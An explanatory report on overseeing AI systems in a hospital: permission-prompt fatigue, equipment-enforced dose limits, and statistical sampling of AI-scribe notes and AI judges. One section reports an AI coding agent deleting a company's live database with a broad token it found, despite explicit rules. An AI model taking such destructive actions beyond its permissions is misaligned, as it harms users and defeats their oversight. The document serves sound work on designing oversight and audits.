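Many agents instead ask their users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a resulting problem called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of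 the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting that automated check, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. People were more careful in a separate study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but still not careful enough to rely on. Participants who approved an agent's actions step by step allowed 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Letting people write their own rules in advance didn't help. In the study's first group of participants, such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval.

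Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. It also warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, since the user may just be tired or behind on a project.

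*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe if it asks the user for approval more often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If it asks about 20 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, an attentive user who catches three-quarters of the dangerous actions they see stops 6. If it asks about all 200, and the user soon tires and catches only a fifth of the dangerous ones, they stop 2.

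People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. Experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. Given Anthropic's results, that advice seems sound only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

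The scribe needs no approval prompts because it has permission for everything on its short list and can't do anything else. However, the doctor's signature on each draft is also a form of approval, and the hospital asks for it 10,000 times a month.

### Limits in the equipment

A bad command to a machine can injure someone before anyone has time to react. Under Anthropic's rule, an infusion pump or a separate controller must enforce the maximum dose. The rule also covers other hazardous equipment, and limits on speed, force and temperature.

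Suppose Claude controls an infusion pump, and the pharmacist has set a maximum of 10 millilitres an hour. If the maximum appears only in Claude's instructions, Claude could misread it or a prompt injection could override it. If the pump enforces the maximum and Claude asks for 100, the pump rejects the request, whatever caused the mistake. This works only if Claude can't change the maximum, so the hospital has to separate permission to set the rate from permission to set the maximum.

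The pump must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic's service fails. Stopping isn't always safe, because some patients need a continuous supply of a drug. The hospital would have to decide in advance, for each drug, whether the pump should stop or continue at a rate a clinician has approved.

A pump's maximum rate doesn't block a wrong rate below it. If the patient should receive 4 millilitres an hour and Claude requests 8, a pump with a limit of 10 will deliver 8. A limit that suits most adults may be far too high for a child, so the limit needs to fit the patient.

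Anthropic's requirements for physical equipment don't apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment carries them out. A hospital that relied on this exemption would be replacing a fixed limit with an approval prompt. Keeping both would be safer, since a nurse who has approved 50 correct rates might well approve the next one without reading it.

### How an agent deleted a company's live data

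PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data, using an access token it found on the machine.

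The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data.

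PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour that doesn't reflect the actual cause. Whatever the cause, the written rules didn't stop the deletion, and the token's permissions allowed it.

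PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. It should have been able to change domains but not delete storage. Instead, it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, but that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane complained that customers couldn't limit a token to particular operations.

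If the token had worked only in staging, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the live database. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, the agent might still have been able to delete live data with a token limited to the live environment. Only a limit on which operations the token allowed would have prevented that. The agent also didn't need this token for its task, so PocketOS could have kept it where the agent couldn't read it.

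Railway has since made volume deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). An agent can still delete the wrong volume, but the customer has time to notice and restore it.

The backups were a separate weakness. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that they were on the same volume as the live data and that customers could no longer see them after the deletion. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but PocketOS did not know for more than a day whether it would get its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar accident at another organisation, where an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season.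 A hospital should keep copies of its records under a separate account that no agent's credentials can open, and practise restoring them.

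## How many outputs must be checked?

An AI scribe with permission to write only one draft can still put a wrong dose in it, and the clinician who signs the note may not notice. To learn how often that happens, the hospital's quality team has to compare some signed notes with their transcripts. How many notes it needs to check depends mostly on how rare the errors are.

The team has to decide what counts as one output, as well as what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found invented statements in 1.47% of them. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors occur independently, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. Suppose the hospital counts each signed note as one output, and calls it faulty if it gives a wrong drug, dose or allergy.

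### The chance of finding an error

If a share *p* of the notes are faulty and the team draws *n* notes at random, each note has a probability of 1 − *p* of being correct. The probability that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the probability of finding at least one faulty note is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

For a 95% chance, the team sets this equal to 0.95 and solves for *n*, which gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

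| Share of notes that are faulty | Notes to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2% |

Finding an error that is ten times rarer requires checking about ten times as many notes. The number to check barely depends on the total, so a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a month also needs to check about 299 to find a fault that affects 1% of them. Under a rule such as "check 5% of outputs", the chance of finding the fault therefore depends on how many notes are written. In a hospital with 10,000 notes, 5% is 500, which would almost certainly include at least one with the fault. In a clinic with 400 notes, 5% is 20, which would include one only about 18% of the time.

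The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed when the sample is a large part of the total, because the team never draws the same note twice. If 10 of the hospital's 10,000 notes are faulty, about 2,590 checks are enough instead of 2,995. But if only one note is faulty, the team has to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Checking a few outputs is enough to find a common fault. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a safety check of 11 rehabilitation discharge summaries, nine of which contained at least one error that a therapist needed to check. The sample is too small to estimate the error rate closely, but it is large enough to show that the problem was common.

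### What a clean sample shows

Even if the team reads 200 notes and finds nothing wrong, the other 9,800 may still contain errors. Vets have the same problem when declaring a herd free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that to be certain, they would have to test every animal with a perfect test, and no perfect test exists.

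The team can, however, work out how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the value of *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

The exact solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials, is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). There is also a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and:

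*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 200 clean notes, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so as many as 150 of the month's 10,000 notes could be faulty. The exact formula gives 1.49%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. After ten clean notes it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Drug safety specialists apply the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

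The rule is useful when a supplier advertises a perfect result. If a company reports no wrong doses in 50 test consultations, the true error rate could still be 6%, which would mean 600 faulty notes a month in the hospital.

### When the sample contains errors

If the team finds some errors, it can estimate the error rate and put a confidence interval around it. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a large sample, the usual approximation is:

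*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *r* is the share of the sample that is faulty. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised the staff. They found that the model had made something up in 50 of them, or 3.4%. The formula gives an interval from 2.5% to 4.3%, close to the published 2.5% to 4.5%.

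The approximation works badly when there are few errors. If the hospital finds four faulty notes in 200, it estimates an error rate of 2%, and the approximation gives a range of 0.1% to 3.9%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 0.5% to 5.0%. The hospital might therefore have anywhere from 55 to 500 faulty notes that month.

Published results can be this uncertain too. TechTarget reported on a hospital tool that wrote 1,274 summaries of patients' stays. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of them and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. The exact interval for that rate extends to 5.4%, which would be 69 of the 1,274 summaries.

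*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends setting a limit on the error rate before the audit begins. If the confidence interval includes that limit, the audit was too small, and the organisation should check more cases or restrict its use of the system. A hospital with a 3% limit would face that choice after finding four errors in 200 notes. Halving the interval's width requires reading about four times as many notes. To estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need about 3,000 notes, or 2,300 after adjusting for the share of the month's notes that the sample would cover.

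All of this assumes that the notes are independent, and notes by the same clinician often aren't. A doctor who mumbles drug names may have ten faulty notes in a row. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample by a "design effect":

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of notes from each clinician, and *ρ* measures how alike one clinician's notes are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Suppose the team takes 20 notes from each of 10 clinicians and *ρ* is 0.05. *D* is then 1.95, and the 200 notes give only as much information as about 103 independent ones. If the team instead takes one note from each of 200 clinicians, *D* is 1 and the notes count as 200 independent ones. Visiting ten clinics is more convenient than visiting 200 clinicians, but a hospital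 with electronic records can draw notes from everyone without extra work.

### When reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *s* of errors (their sensitivity), they find an error in a share *ps* of notes instead of *p*, and the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)*ⁿ*. If 1% of notes contain an error, reviewers who notice 60% of errors find one in only 0.6% of notes, so they must check 498 notes instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% of notes contain an error, they must check 4,992.

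The rule of three changes in the same way, to 3/(*ns*). If reviewers find no faults in 200 notes, the upper limit on the fault rate is 2.5% rather than 1.5%. If they find four faulty notes, the best estimate is that the sample contained six or seven.

A sensitivity of 60% may be optimistic. Fox and colleagues describe a scribe company's study of 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians noticed errors in about a quarter of the faulty notes. The automated reviewer was probably wrong in some cases, since the company deliberately chose two methods that differed in sensitivity.

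Reviewers can also flag notes that are correct. If they do this to a share *f* of the good notes, the share they flag in total is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and rearranging gives the true error rate:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers flag 2% of notes and notice 60% of errors. With no false flags, the true error rate is 3.3%. If they wrongly flag 1% of good notes, the true rate is 1.7%. A second reviewer who checks every flagged note can remove most of the false flags, and this takes little time because so few notes are flagged. Finding out what the reviewers miss is harder. The hospital can put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in copies of real notes and count how many the reviewers notice.

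### Passing or failing a month's notes

Managers often want a simple decision rather than an interval. Factories use acceptance sampling for this. As *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains, the buyer sets a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*, then accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than *c* defective items.

Suppose the hospital checks 200 notes a month and allows at most two faulty ones. The month passes if the sample contains no faulty notes, one or two, and the probability of that is:

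(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸

The numbers 200 and 19,900 are the ways to choose one note or two from 200. At a 1% error rate, the three terms are 13.4%, 27.1% and 27.2%, so the month passes about 68% of the time. The table compares this rule with two others:

| True error rate | 200 notes, at most 2 faulty | 200 notes, at most 4 faulty | 600 notes, at most 10 faulty |
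|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 68% | 95% | 96% |
| 2% | 24% | 63% | 35% |
| 3% | 6% | 28% | 3% |

Plotting any of these columns gives that plan's operating characteristic curve. If the hospital considers a 1% error rate acceptable and 3% unacceptable, allowing two faulty notes catches most months at 3% but raises many false alarms. A scribe with a constant 1% error rate would fail about four months a year and have less than a 1% chance of passing all twelve. After a few investigations that found nothing, staff might well start to ignore the results. Allowing four faulty notes nearly eliminates the false alarms, but a 3% error rate then passes more than a quarter of the time. The hospital can reduce both false alarms and missed problems only by checking more notes.

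The hospital can get part of the benefit of a larger sample with less reading by drawing a second 200 notes only when the first 200 fail. If it acts only when both samples fail, it will act in about 10% of months when the scribe's error rate is a steady 1%, and in about 88% when the rate is 3%. At a 1% error rate, the team would read an average of 265 notes a month instead of 600.

These probabilities also depend on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they notice 60% of errors, a true error rate of 3% looks like 1.8%, and the original rule passes it 30% of the time instead of 6%. A hospital that doesn't know its reviewers' sensitivity could therefore be applying a more lenient rule than it intended.

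### Repeated samples and drift

A sample describes only the period it was drawn from. To detect drift, the team has to repeat the sampling with the same definition of an error, preferably with the same reviewers, and compare the error counts.

Small samples detect gradual drift slowly. Suppose the usual error rate is 2%, so a monthly sample of 200 notes contains four faulty ones on average. The team investigates if it finds ten or more, which is about three standard deviations above the average. If the error rate stays at 2%, that happens by chance about once in 11 years. If the rate doubles to 4%, each sample has a 28% chance of reaching ten, and the first alarm comes after an average of 3.6 months. By then, clinicians have signed about 700 extra faulty notes because of the drift. Sampling 200 notes every week would shorten the delay to 3.6 weeks, but would take four times as much reading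 and raise a false alarm about every two and a half years.

A sudden large change is much easier to detect. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes one during the introduction of an AI scribe at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. Professional coders checked whether the notes contained evidence for the diagnosis codes that clinicians had entered. The share of codes with support fell from 79% (95% confidence interval 72% to 86%) to 35% (28% to 42%). The intervals are so far apart that chance can't plausibly explain the drop.

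Accuracy had fallen because the new note template, unlike the old one, did not copy the clinician's diagnoses into the note as a reminder to document the evidence. After the hospitals redesigned the template and trained the users, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The project also monitored how long clinicians spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. Neither measure changed significantly around the time of the repair, so an organisation that watched only those figures could have missed the problem. But the coders' manual reviews took almost 600 hours during the pilot, and the hospitals then built an AI tool to do the initial screening.

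*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests weekly or monthly reviews in a clinical setting, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. The regular reviews limit how long a fault can go unnoticed if nobody reports it. The extra ones are for when the hospital has a specific reason to doubt its earlier results.

The team should read more notes than usual in the first weeks after a model update, because earlier samples come from a system that the hospital no longer uses. Suppose the team has read 200 notes a month for a year without finding an error. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/2,400, or about 0.13%. If the supplier then replaces the model, the limit is back at 1.5% after the team's first 200 clean notes from the new one.

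The hospital can also run a fixed set of recorded consultations through the scribe before and after an update. Using the same consultations rules out a change in the patients as the cause of any difference in the results. Staff at Stanford's hospitals repeat a similar test for routine automated tasks, such as screening patients for transfer, whenever a developer updates or withdraws a model. They also extract some patients' records again and compare them with the original test data, which can reveal a fault in the records system rather than the model. A hospital whose supplier gives no version numbers could run its set every week.

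### How many notes clinicians use before a fault is found

With a monthly check, clinicians can sign and use up to 10,000 notes before the team looks at any of them. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, clinicians will sign an average of 5,000 notes between its start and the next check. These figures assume the best case, in which the fault is so common that the first sample is certain to include an affected note.

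The team may need several samples to find a rarer fault. If each sample finds it with probability *q*, this takes 1/*q* samples on average. The table shows how many notes clinicians use, on average, before the first detection, comparing one sample of 200 notes a month with one of 50 a week. It assumes that a month has four weeks, each sample comes from the latest day's notes, and reviewers read it immediately and miss nothing.

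| Share of notes with the fault | 200 notes once a month | 50 notes once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 6,500 | 5,100 |
| 0.1% | 50,100 | 50,000 |

Spreading the same amount of reading over the month helps the team find common faults much sooner. It barely speeds up finding rare ones, because that delay depends almost entirely on how many notes the team reads. If the team takes a week to read its monthly sample, clinicians use roughly another 2,500 notes in the meantime.

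When the team finds a fault, it can look for the same mistake in the notes it didn't sample. For example, if the scribe has been inventing physical examinations after telephone calls, the team can use the appointment system to list every telephone visit since the last update and correct those notes. But the correction comes too late if a patient has already taken a wrong dose. In the Kenyan clinics, the physicians who reviewed the records found actively harmful advice from the model in 115 of the 1,469 records, and in 67 cases the advice was already in the final documentation. Because they reviewed the records after the visits, their work could improve the system but not protect those patients at the time.

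### Samples of AI-drafted notes in real hospitals

UC Davis Health in California checked a sample of notes drafted by an AI scribe before introducing the scribe more widely. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%.

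A short survey defined four kinds of error. An accidental inclusion was something from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. An omission was missing information the physician would have included, and a hallucination was something nobody had discussed. Bias meant wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. The physician rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected. A misreported date of exposure to COVID-19 scored 2, and a wrong dose in the treatment plan scored 4.

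Physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Most errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5. The approximate 95% confidence interval for that figure is 3% to 8%. At 5.3%, clinicians at the invented hospital would need to catch about 530 such drafts a month.

That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and this was not a random sample. The physicians were volunteers who had chosen to try the scribe early. Taylor and colleagues asked each of them to evaluate 20 notes, and most did fewer. They judged drafts of their own visits from memory, usually on the same day, so they could have missed an omission for the same reason they might miss it when signing the note. The survey's great advantage was that it took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, which makes it realistic to repeat.

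The programme sampled only drafts, but the supplier provided data on how physicians edited 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the shares of untouched and heavily edited notes over time. A rise in untouched notes might mean that the scribe had improved or that physicians had stopped reading carefully, so the hospital would still need to read some notes to find out which.

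*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's hospitals sampled summaries from ChatEHR before and after its launch. ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. An AI judge counted the unsupported claims in the summaries, which were either hallucinations, with no basis in the record, or inaccuracies, which contradicted it. In July 2025, during the pilot, 447 summaries had an average of 2.49 unsupported claims each. From September to December, after the launch, the team sampled 10% of all conversations, which contained 719 summaries with an average of 2.33 each.

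Using the same definition and method both times gave the team a good basis for detecting drift. The small improvement doesn't necessarily mean the system got better, because the pilot had about 150 users and the later period had more than 1,000, who may have asked for different summaries.

Stanford also let users rate each answer, but only about 5% did. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, relied more heavily on ratings when it tested a scribe in 2024. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* reports that the pilot covered 63,000 visits. Clinicians rated 14% of them, almost 9,000, and gave one or two stars to 7% of those. That is far more feedback than UC Davis collected, and Kaiser's supplier used it to make rapid improvements. But a doctor who doesn't notice a wrong dose may give the note five stars, and nobody knows how the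 other 86% of visits would have been rated. To estimate an error rate, a hospital would do better to compare a few hundred randomly chosen notes with their transcripts.

Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians scored 494 notes from one to five and gave 86.6% a four or five for accuracy. This percentage can't be converted into an error rate, because a note with one dangerous mistake and 30 correct sentences might still seem very accurate.

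### Errors too rare to sample

Sampling becomes impractical for the rarest errors, which may also be the most serious. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare a note with its transcript. Checking 299 notes, enough to find a fault in 1% of notes, takes about 50 hours. To find a fault in one note in 10,000, the team must check 29,956 notes, which is the hospital's entire output for three months. That takes almost 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work for one person.

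If the scribe drops a life-threatening allergy from one note in 100,000, the team would have to read nearly 300,000 notes for a 95% chance of finding a case. The hospital takes two and a half years to produce that many, and about three of them would contain this error. Monthly samples of 200 notes would almost certainly miss all three, so a clean sample would give the hospital almost no information about this danger.

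*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that hospitals can't rely on later audits or user complaints alone to monitor quality. For rare and serious errors, the hospital needs checks that run on every note or action before it can cause harm. For example, the prescribing system can compare each new drug with the allergies already in the patient's record. Software can do this 10,000 times a month, but only for errors that someone has foreseen and written a rule to catch.

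## Which outputs should be checked first, and can another model check them?

The hospital's quality team has time to read about 200 of the month's 10,000 signed notes. If it picks them at random, most will come from simple visits where little could go wrong. It can learn more by oversampling the kinds of notes most likely to contain errors, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the overall error rate. It could also have a second model read all 10,000.

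### Reading more of the risky notes

In stratified sampling, the team divides the notes into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 8,000 of the notes are routine and 2,000 are complex, meaning the patient takes at least five drugs or the clinician changed a dose. A random sample of 200 from all the notes would include about 40 complex ones. The team instead reads 100 of each kind and finds one faulty routine note and eight faulty complex ones.

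Nine faulty notes in 200 is 4.5%, but that is too high for the month as a whole, because complex notes make up half the sample and only a fifth of the total. The team has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all notes:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%

The team can get the same answer by weighting each sampled note by the number of notes it represents. A routine note stands for 80 notes and a complex one for 20, so one faulty routine note and eight faulty complex notes give an estimated 80 + (8 × 20) = 240 faulty notes for the month. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because a note with a one-in-80 chance of selection counts 80 times. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, credits the method to a 1952 article by Horvitz and Thompson. The result is unbiased, meaning that if the team repeated the sampling many times, its estimates would average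 out at the true rate.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of 200, so the overall figure is only slightly more precise. The larger benefit is that the team has read 100 complex notes instead of 40, and so knows much more about the group where most of the errors are.

The team can sample complex notes too heavily. If it reads 180 of them and only 20 routine ones, each faulty routine note counts as 400 in the estimate, and the interval widens to about 3.6 points either side.

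### Why some of the sample must stay random

Weighting works only if every note has some chance of selection. A rule for picking risky notes covers only the dangers that someone has already thought of. Suppose the team reads only complex notes, and the scribe starts inventing physical examinations after routine telephone calls. The team would never see these notes, and no weighting could correct for that.

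The same applies if software ranks every note by risk and the team starts at the top. Suppose the team reads the 150 highest-ranked notes and 50 random ones from the other 9,850. If 30 of the top 150 are faulty and so is one of the 50, the estimate is 30 + 197 = 227 faulty notes. This estimate is very rough because 197 of the 227 are extrapolated from one faulty note. If all 50 had been correct, the error rate among the lower-ranked notes could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, or about 590 faulty notes.

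The random notes also test the ranking. If they contain errors as often as the top 150 do, the software isn't finding the risky notes and the team should stop using it.

### What makes an output worth reviewing

The obvious way to rank outputs is by how likely they are to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviewers' time, because some errors are easy to suspect and hard to correct. They propose a score with four parts:

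review value = (likelihood of error × scope for correction × impact) / cost of review

Suppose one note has a 90% chance of being wrong, but the recording is so poor that a reviewer has only a 10% chance of establishing what the doctor said. Another has a 50% chance of being wrong and contains a dose that a reviewer has a 90% chance of checking successfully against the transcript. If impact and review effort are equal, the scores are 0.09 and 0.45, so the reviewer should start with the second note, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

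Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers based on two public collections, one of questions about financial tables and one of scientific claims. Half the answers were correct. The researchers had put errors into the other 360, for example by changing a number, reversing the direction of a trend or overstating how widely a finding applied. They then compared rankings on the assumption that reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, or 144:

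| Order of review | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Likelihood of error | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |

The two rankings leave nearly the same share of wrong answers unreviewed. A large difference was unlikely, because 144 reviews can't cover 360 wrong answers and at least 60% would go unreviewed under any ranking. But ranking by likelihood of error led to about 43 corrections, while ranking by review value led to about 102.

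The review-value ranking led to more corrections and found nearly all the changed numbers, but it left every overstated finding unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, it left 66.8% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the simpler ranking. A hospital that followed it might correct many dates but miss a note that turns a suspected cancer into a confirmed one. This is another reason to also review a random share of outputs.

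The main test involved no human reviewers. Park and colleagues decided in advance how correctable each type of error was, from 1.00 for a changed number to 0.09 for an overstated finding, and fixed rules determined which corrections succeeded. They also assumed that every review took the same resources. The advantage of choosing outputs by review value rather than likelihood of error disappeared when they raised the underlying scores by 0.2. It remained when only 5% of the answers were wrong, which is closer to a hospital's situation. There, 55.1% of wrong answers stayed uncorrected under review value, compared with 63.2% under likelihood of error.

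Their measure doesn't count stopping a wrong answer unless the reviewer also corrects it. In a hospital, stopping the error would often be the most useful thing a reviewer could do. Someone who can't tell from a bad recording whether the dose was 15 milligrams or 50 can still phone the doctor before the patient takes it. The hospital should count any action that prevents harm, and put notes that someone will soon act on near the top of the review list.

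### Using one model to check another

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer. The hospital needs the second kind to compare each note with its transcript.

Stanford's ChatEHR team built a judge like this. Shah and colleagues explain that their software cuts each summary into short passages and, for each one, finds up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports every relevant fact in the summary. If the search misses the right page of the record, the judge could mark a true statement as unsupported. Shah and colleagues report the judge's error counts and don't describe adjusting them against a sample that people had checked.

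Judges also have biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the best-known ones. Judges may favour an answer because of its place in the order (position bias), length (verbosity bias) or emotional tone (sentiment bias), or because they wrote it themselves (self-preference).

Some of these biases have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from this year's language-model judges, though all five it tested still had a verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured very little verbosity bias in 21 judges, but it used only one benchmark for this and warns against generalising from it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position, verbosity and self-preference biases in judges that assess images as well as text.

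Position bias doesn't matter when a judge reads one note at a time. Verbosity bias could still matter, because the judge may score a long note higher even though the extra length gives the scribe more chances to make a mistake. Self-preference is a concern if the scribe and the judge run on the same model, and a hospital may not know which model its scribe uses.

The choice of judge makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* reports kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On a benchmark of difficult comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875, GPT-5.4 0.606 and the older GPT-4o 0.309.

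### When both models have the same blind spot

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Using a judge from a different developer, or a panel of several judges, might avoid this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much independence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to asking whether a transcript supports a statement in a note. For each of the 1,000 items in the main test, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

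If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The design effect applies here too, with judges in place of notes by the same clinician. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member.

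Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable and the rates don't carry over to visit notes. The correlation is harder to dismiss because it was similar in two other sets of sentences and in a test where the judges chose between answers, and shared difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

*JuryProbe* (2026) looks at the most worrying case, where several judges approve the same false statement. It proposes sending risky approvals for another check against source material. That would help the hospital only if the source is right. A panel of judges, like voting, can't catch a dose that was transcribed incorrectly. To find these errors, the people who check the judge have to listen to the recording.

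### Correcting the judge with a human-checked sample

The hospital can use a biased judge if it measures the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this. The judge grades every output, people grade a random subset, and the estimate is:

the judge's average over all outputs + the average of (human grade − judge's grade) in the subset

Suppose a faulty note scores 1 and a correct one 0. The judge flags 400 of the 10,000 notes, or 4%. The quality team then checks 200 random notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. It finds four faulty notes that the judge passed and clears two that the judge flagged. On average, the human grade is (4 − 2)/200, or one percentage point, higher than the judge's. The corrected error rate is 4% + 1% = 5%.

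*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. A bad judge makes it less precise but doesn't distort it. In this example the team found 10 faulty notes in its 200, so its own results also give 5%. Adding the judge narrows the 95% interval from about 3.0 points either side to about 2.4, as if the team had read roughly 310 notes.

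The correction fixes the average but doesn't change the verdicts on individual notes. At the rates in the sample, about 200 of the month's notes are faulty and unflagged, and the corrected figure doesn't show which ones.

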